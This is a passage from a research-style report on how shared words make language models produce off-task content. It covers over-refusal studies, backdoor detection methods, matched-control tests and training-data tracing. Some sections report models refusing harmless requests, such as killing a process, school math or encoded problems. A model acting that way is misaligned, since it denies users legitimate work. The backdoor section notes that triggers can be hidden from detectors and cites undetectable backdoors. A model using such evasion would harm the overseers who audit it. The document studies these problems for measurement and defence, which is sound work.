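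*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used XSTest to separate the effect of alarming wording from that of harmful content. It compared four groups of 120 prompts, covering each combination of harmful or harmless content with alarming or non-alarming wording. In a statistical model of the refusals, harmful content had a log-odds coefficient of 5.12, which means it multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 167 (e^5.12). Alarming wording had a coefficient of 2.20, which multiplied the odds by about 9 (e^2.20).

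If a plain, harmless request had a 1% chance of being refused, alarming wording would raise it to about 8%, and harmful content without such wording would raise it to about 63%. Wording had a clear effect, but content mattered much more. The study counted every harmless XSTest prompt as alarming, even those without a word from its list of alarming terms, so the estimated effect of wording doesn't apply only to single words like "kill".

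Refusals can also spread through words that aren't alarming. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model learns to refuse a harmful request, it also links the harmless parts of that request to refusal. One training request was for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents. The researchers removed the harmful part and asked how to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. They then made three more versions, each less like the original, and tested a Llama 3 model that had previously refused very little.

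| Harmless request | Refused before safety training | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the training request | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Lightly rewording the requests made almost no difference, which is evidence against a link to one exact phrase. But the reworded requests kept words like "filing cabinet", so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of wording from the effect of subject.

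The remedy supports the researchers' explanation. After safety training that included about 22,000 general requests with helpful answers, the model refused 96% of school math problems. When Xue and colleagues replaced those requests with 248 harmless ones modeled on the harmful training requests, it refused 1% of the math problems. But the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test.

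Refusing to explain how to kill a process is a borderline case of lexical collision. The word "kill" triggers the refusal because it also appears in requests the model learned to refuse, and the reply is off-task. But the refusal is a trained behavior that would be much the same for any forbidden subject, and it needn't contain anything from another text. If the model went on to discuss murder laws, the collision would be clearer, because the reply would contain content tied to another use of "kill". Replacing "kill" with "stop" would test whether either reply depended on the word.

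### Could backdoor detectors find accidental collisions?

Some detectors look for traces of a trigger in the weights. Khilar subtracts the weights of the original model from those of a fine-tuned one, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed, and scores how strongly the change affects each token. The scores need a comparison, because even two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one model rank tokens in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates

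z = (token's score in the suspect model − its average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

In two small models, one with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the high score only identifies the trigger and doesn't show how it works. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A creator who knows about the method can also hide the trace without weakening the backdoor.

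This method would be hard to use on the Linda puzzle. A model probably learned the puzzle in pretraining, so there is no earlier version with the same abilities but without the puzzle. The method suits links that arise in fine-tuning much better, because the original model is available for comparison. For example, researchers could use it to look for "vermilion" in a model fine-tuned on the text about hurricanes and joy.

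Other detectors run the model. Lelle added 21 different opening phrases to the test messages, recorded how often each one produced the payload, and subtracted the average rate from the highest. The difference was at most 2.5 percentage points for clean models and about 70 points for two fully backdoored ones. The test detected all 30 backdoored models when the phrases included other RFC citations, but only 25 when none mentioned an RFC.

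A version of this test could work for accidental collisions. Researchers could try each of 21 first names in the bank complaint and count how often the lecture appears in the replies. If it appeared in 30% of replies with "Linda" and never with the other names, the average across all 21 names would be 1.4%, and the rate for "Linda" would be 28.6 points higher. The researchers would need to suspect both the lecture and the kind of word in advance, just as Lelle's test needed phrases close to the trigger.

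Trigger inversion starts from a given output and searches for an input that produces it. Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful approach in their program, but they consider traditional detection infeasible for today's large language models because these models accept so many possible inputs. For a collision, the search could start from the unwanted lecture and look for words that make it likely. It might return "probability puzzle" instead of "Linda", because an ordinary relevant phrase can also bring up the lecture.

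Methods that look for unusual internal activity could miss accidental links. Chen and colleagues found that in CodeBERT, a programming model, inputs with planted triggers formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with normal ones.

Even when a detector finds a suspicious link, it can't show whether someone planted it, because an accidental link can look the same. A clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that leave a model looking exactly like a normally trained one and work only for someone with a secret key. To find out whether someone planted a link, investigators would need the training data or a record of who changed the model.

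## Can collisions be measured as a robustness failure?

Researchers can measure a suspected collision by replacing the shared word with a matched control word and comparing how often the off-task content appears with each. A model is robust if changes that shouldn't matter leave its output essentially the same, so a collision is a robustness failure only if the replacement leaves the task unchanged.

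### Turning the definition into a number

The effect of the shared word is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(C | prompt with the shared word) − P(C | matched control)

Here, C means that the reply contains the off-task content. If the lecture on the conjunction fallacy appears in 15% of summaries when the teller's name is Linda and in 5% when it is Susan, the effect is 10 percentage points. An effect of zero means that the name makes no difference.

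C must be off-task and tied to another source of the word, which covers two of the three conditions in the definition. The formula can't show the third, that the model learned a text containing the same word, so that requires separate evidence, preferably from the training data.

### Choosing the controls

A good control matches the suspected word in three ways:

- Frequency. A rare name has few competing associations, so a model may treat it differently from a common one for reasons unrelated to the puzzle.
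- Token length. If "Linda" is one token and its replacement is four, the replacement also changes the length of the prompt and the position of everything after it.
- Meaning. "Susan" keeps the teller's gender and suggests a similar age, while "Bob" changes the gender.

No replacement matches perfectly. "Susan" may have associations of its own, so it is safer to use 10 or 20 names and check whether "Linda" stands out from all of them. Among substitutes for "bank teller", "cashier" is broader and "bank clerk" is less specific about the job. If several substitutes with different flaws all make the lecture appear less often, no single flaw is likely to explain the drop.

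Even a well-matched replacement may affect a model's answer simply because it changes the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer to 14.1%, so the first figure by itself is not good evidence of gender bias.

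Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each targeted change with a harmless paraphrase that alters about the same share of tokens, because larger edits have larger effects. On one question about medical triage, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. The researchers then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing did.

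For the bank complaint, this means adding a version that keeps "Linda" but changes another word, such as "money" to "cash". If that change reduces the lecture as much as changing "Linda" to "Susan" does, the effect isn't specific to the name.

A test also needs one change that should affect the output and one that should not. Yang and colleagues confirmed that their method could detect an obvious effect by switching the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, and found almost no effect. In the bank test, asking about the Linda puzzle should produce the lecture, and changing the disputed fee from $30 to $31 should make no difference.

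### Fixing the content in advance

Researchers should write down what counts as C before they read the replies they will analyze. For the bank complaint, they might count any reply that mentions the conjunction fallacy or compares the probability of one description with the probability of two together.

Without such a rule, a finding can arise by chance. Someone who compares 20 kinds of odd content between the two versions, with an independent 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Researchers can look for candidates in one set of replies if they test them on a new set. *FutureBench* (2026), a study of whether models adopt false answers from a passage, handles a related problem by naming one comparison as its main test and labeling the others exploratory.

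Scoring rules set in advance can be too strict. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but found that some other answers were also logically valid. They reported results with and without counting those answers as correct, and both pointed in the same direction.

Another language model can judge the replies if people check a sample. In the riddle study, a human coder independently scored 240 replies and agreed closely with the model. But the judge could be subject to the same collision. Given a reply with "Linda" and "bank teller", it might detect a reference to the puzzle where there is none. A program should therefore replace the name in every reply with the same placeholder before the model judges it. This also hides from the judge which version produced the reply.

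### Collecting the replies

The test should use many different complaints, each in both versions. Running one complaint 200 times would show only how the model handles that complaint. If researchers collect several replies to each complaint, they should calculate uncertainty from the variation between complaints, because replies to the same prompt aren't independent.

They also need to choose the complaints before seeing how the model responds. If they keep only complaints that have already produced the lecture, some of those lectures will have been flukes, and the rate will tend to fall after any change, even an irrelevant one.

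Sampling settings can also affect the result. Gonen and colleagues ran their prompts at four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. In the Llama models, semantic leakage was highest when the model always picked the most probable token, while the GPT models showed no clear trend. A collision test should use the settings people use in practice and report them.

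Finally, 200 pairs are too few to find a rare collision. If the lecture never appears in 200 replies, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank tests 200 complaints. The model summarizes each one twice, once with "Linda" and once with "Susan".

| | Lecture with "Susan" | No lecture with "Susan" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
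| Lecture with "Linda" | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| No lecture with "Linda" | 4 | 166 | 170 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The lecture appears in 30 of 200 replies with "Linda" (15%) and in 10 of 200 with "Susan" (5%), so the effect is 10 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a difference between pairs. It uses only the 28 pairs in which the two versions disagree. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, pairs with the same result in both versions carry no information about a difference. If the name had no effect, the 28 pairs should split about evenly, as if someone had tossed a coin for each. With b = 24 and c = 4, the statistic is

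χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 28 ≈ 14.3

If there were no real difference, about 5% of tests would give a value above 3.84, and about 0.02% would give 14.3 or more. The Ukrainian grammar study uses a more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives 19² / 28, or about 12.9, and leads to the same conclusion.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 5 to 15 points, so the test is much better at showing that an effect exists than at measuring its size.

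This result would show that changing "Linda" to "Susan" makes the lecture rarer in this model, on complaints like these. It wouldn't show that the name caused the lecture in all 24 pairs where only "Linda" produced it. The model samples its words, so some pairs will differ by chance, as the four pairs where only "Susan" produced it suggest. The ten lectures with "Susan" also show that the model can produce the lecture without "Linda", perhaps because of "bank teller".

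*A Peek into Token Bias* uses the same test, but only on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The test also works on the open-ended replies here, because judging whether each reply contains C gives a yes or no. However, any errors by the judge become part of the result.

### What existing measures test

None of the measures from research on related effects tests all three conditions for a lexical collision.

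| Measure | The prompt and a learned text share wording | Content from that text appears in the output | The content is off-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | No, the link may be meaning alone | Partly, through similarity to a concept | Partly, depending on the prompt |
| Contextual entrainment | No, the word only has to be in the prompt | No, it measures copying | Partly, when the context is irrelevant |
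| Priming score | Partly, since the text is known but may share only a theme | Partly, through the probability of one keyword | Partly, since the answer may be wrong but on the subject |
| Accuracy on changed riddles | Partly, since the original is famous but may not be memorized | Partly, since errors can have other causes | Partly, since a correct answer can include off-task remarks |
| False-activation rate | No, the full trigger is absent | Yes, the payload is known | Usually |
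| Matched-control effect | Only with evidence about the training data | Yes, if C is specific enough | Yes, if C is defined that way |

Liu and Chu also measured distraction, which is closer to a collision. It works like their entrainment score, but for a sentence that is not in the prompt. To test for a collision, researchers could use the opening of the lecture as that sentence and compare its average log-probability per token after the "Linda" and "Susan" prompts. This could reveal an effect too small to show up in 200 replies. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds that a Qwen model would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%, but rarely changed the model's answer.

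Averaging over a long sentence can hide a large effect on its first few tokens, because once the lecture has started, each word depends mostly on the words before it. The measure also covers only one wording of the lecture and requires token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

### Does a difference mean the model has failed?

The argument for treating a collision as a robustness failure has three premises:

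1. Replacing the word leaves the task the same.
2. If the task is the same, the right answer stays the same.
3. The model's answer changes.

If all three hold, the model is responding to something that shouldn't matter. *A Peek into Token Bias* bases its tests on this argument and cites Tversky and Kahneman's principle of invariance, under which a rational person makes the same choice when the same problem is worded differently.

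The argument is weakest where a replacement changes the meaning. Swapping a patient's gender can change which diagnosis is most likely, so a different answer may be correct. But a change in meaning matters only if it affects something the right answer depends on. In one example from *A Peek into Token Bias*, Taylor Swift is about to go on tour, and the question is whether it is more likely that her first show flops, or that it flops and she then sells over a million tickets for the whole tour. Replacing her with an unknown Lauren changes what a reader knows about the singer, but the first option is still at least as probable because the second includes it.

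Researchers can guarantee that a problem stays the same by changing its text only in reversible ways. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 such changes to problems from a US mathematics competition. For example, they wrote words backwards, mixed two problems together or inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives. They gave the model the rule for undoing each change and used a program to verify that the rule restored the original text.

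The best models tested mostly handled the altered prompts, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of them. The open models' accuracy fell by up to 54% on average. The changes preserve the problem but require the model to decode it. The instructions also tell the model to restore the original problem before solving it, which brings any familiar wording back into the context. The benchmark is therefore a poor test for lexical collisions, since such a test needs a small change that permanently removes the familiar word.

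Another difficulty is that open-ended tasks have no single right answer. Two summaries of a complaint can differ in every sentence and both be good. The collision test avoids this problem by checking only whether the reply contains C, which no good summary should.

Sometimes C does no harm. The lecture on the conjunction fallacy is correct, and the branch manager can skip it. Gonen and colleagues similarly consider semantic leakage neither good nor bad in itself, because its consequences depend on the user and the setting. But the bank employee asked for two sentences and got an extra paragraph, so the model failed to follow the instruction, even if the consequences were minor. Reports of collisions should give the frequency and the harm separately, because a harmless lecture in 10% of summaries may matter less than a false criminal record in 0.01%.

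A changed answer is also not enough to show a collision, since a model may change its answer after almost any edit. Repeating the same prompt shows only how much the replies vary by chance, so the effect should also be compared with that of paraphrasing the prompt. In Yang and colleagues' medical tests, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. Comparing with paraphrases may also miss real effects, because a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning and make the baseline too high.

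### When the training data are closed

Most leading companies don't publish their training data. Outside researchers can still show that a name changes a model's output, but they can't show directly that the model learned the content from a text with the same name. So a closed model can fail the robustness test without outsiders being able to confirm that a lexical collision was the cause.

The prefix test is a partial check. If the model can recite the Linda puzzle from its opening words, the puzzle is almost certainly stored in its weights. But reciting it doesn't prove that the puzzle caused the lecture in the bank summary, and a model that fails to recite it may still have learned it.

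Open models allow a more direct search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between an OLMo model's reply and that model's entire training data, which for the largest version is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes only about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

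OLMoTrace processes a reply as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that also occur in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the prompt and the reply.

This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply. In one case, a story in the style of Tolkien contained the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits.

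To investigate the bank summary, researchers could trace the lecture to matching documents and check whether those also mention Linda and a bank teller. They could then count how many documents contain both terms, and what share of those also contain "conjunction fallacy". A high share would make the proposed link more plausible. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine with a public website that can do such counts on very large collections of web text. Counts can also help researchers choose control names that are about as common as "Linda" but rarely appear near the puzzle. For a closed model, researchers can search public web text instead of the real training data, but this gives weaker evidence.

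A match doesn't prove that a document caused the output, as the OLMoTrace paper warns. Exact search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables and functions. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke a long match into short pieces that occur in many files. A lecture that a model has paraphrased would cause the same problem. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that also finds near matches, with some words replaced, added or missing.

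Finding nothing is also inconclusive, since Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that models can complete passages even when researchers have deleted every exact copy from the training data. The strongest test is to train the model again without the Linda puzzle and its near-copies. This is expensive, but several studies can share one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines many experiments on training data in a single run, including one that removes every exact copy of 1,000 memorized passages.

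### Familiar wording usually helps

A model that ignored familiar wording would have fewer collisions, but it would probably be worse at other things. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) counted how often each run of seven tokens in a test question occurred in the training data of four small open models, then gave each question a popularity score from 1 to 10. On most tests that require knowledge of the world or of a story's context, the models did better when the wording was more popular, by as much as 20% on a test about everyday physical objects. The difference was small on tests of grammar.

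Most of these tests offer two possible answers, and in those cases the researchers compared how popular the right and wrong answers were. A model that simply preferred familiar wording would do well only when the right answer was the more familiar one. The results may therefore partly reflect this preference, which both produces correct answers and causes collisions.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, most of them rarer than the original words. The table shows OLMo 7B's accuracy.

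| Test | Original wording | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a story passage | 70.8% | 54.0% |
| Everyday physical tasks | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| Cause and effect | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 89.7% | 76.0% |

Another model classified about 95% of a sample of the changed sentences as keeping their meaning, so changes in meaning probably don't explain most of the drop. But a synonym can make a sentence awkward without changing its meaning, and this awkwardness could explain why accuracy also fell on grammar, where popularity had made little difference.

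The benefit didn't seem to come from memorizing the test questions. Two standard kinds of memorization measure, one of them based on completing the second half of a question, predicted whether a model would answer correctly no better than always guessing that it would.

Anyone trying to reduce collisions should also measure accuracy, because a change that eliminates the lecture may not be worth making if it also makes the model worse at recalling facts from their usual wording. These results come from older models with at most 7 billion weights, so the tradeoff may differ in the strongest models of late 2026.

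### Scoring consistency across variants

A low average error rate can hide a problem for people who need every reply to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about pictures. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that keep the logic but change details such as names or layout, which may change the right answer.

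The researchers ran each question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. The score for a family is the product of this value for its four questions. A few examples show how strict it is:

| Correct answers out of six, for each question | Ordinary accuracy | Family score |
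|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 96% | 33% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 92% | 11% |
| 6, 6, 6, 3 | 88% | 0% |

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had an ordinary accuracy of 97.8% and an average family score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 had 91.2% and 63.0%, though counting refusals as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* is less strict, since it reports average accuracy for each kind of change and doesn't require a model to solve every version of a problem.

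Among the 12 best models, most question families with any errors had them on only one of the four variants. The models therefore usually had the necessary ability but failed to apply it to a particular variant. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant; in one family, 15 of the 18 models did. Something must make that variant difficult, but the test can't show whether it is the wording, because variants can differ in other ways too.

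About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. In about 8%, the model gave the answer to a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. These mistakes made up less than 1% of all answers, but the models of late 2026, as a group, still made them. A language model assigned the causes, and Kelly and colleagues call the shares approximate. They also kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

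The same kind of score would work for collisions. A family could be one complaint written with four different names for the teller. The score would be the chance that all 16 replies, four for each name, are free of off-task content. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of containing some, the score would be about 85%. The bank could use this score to estimate how often a batch of summaries would be free of off-task content, but it would still need the matched-control effect to know whether the name caused the problem.
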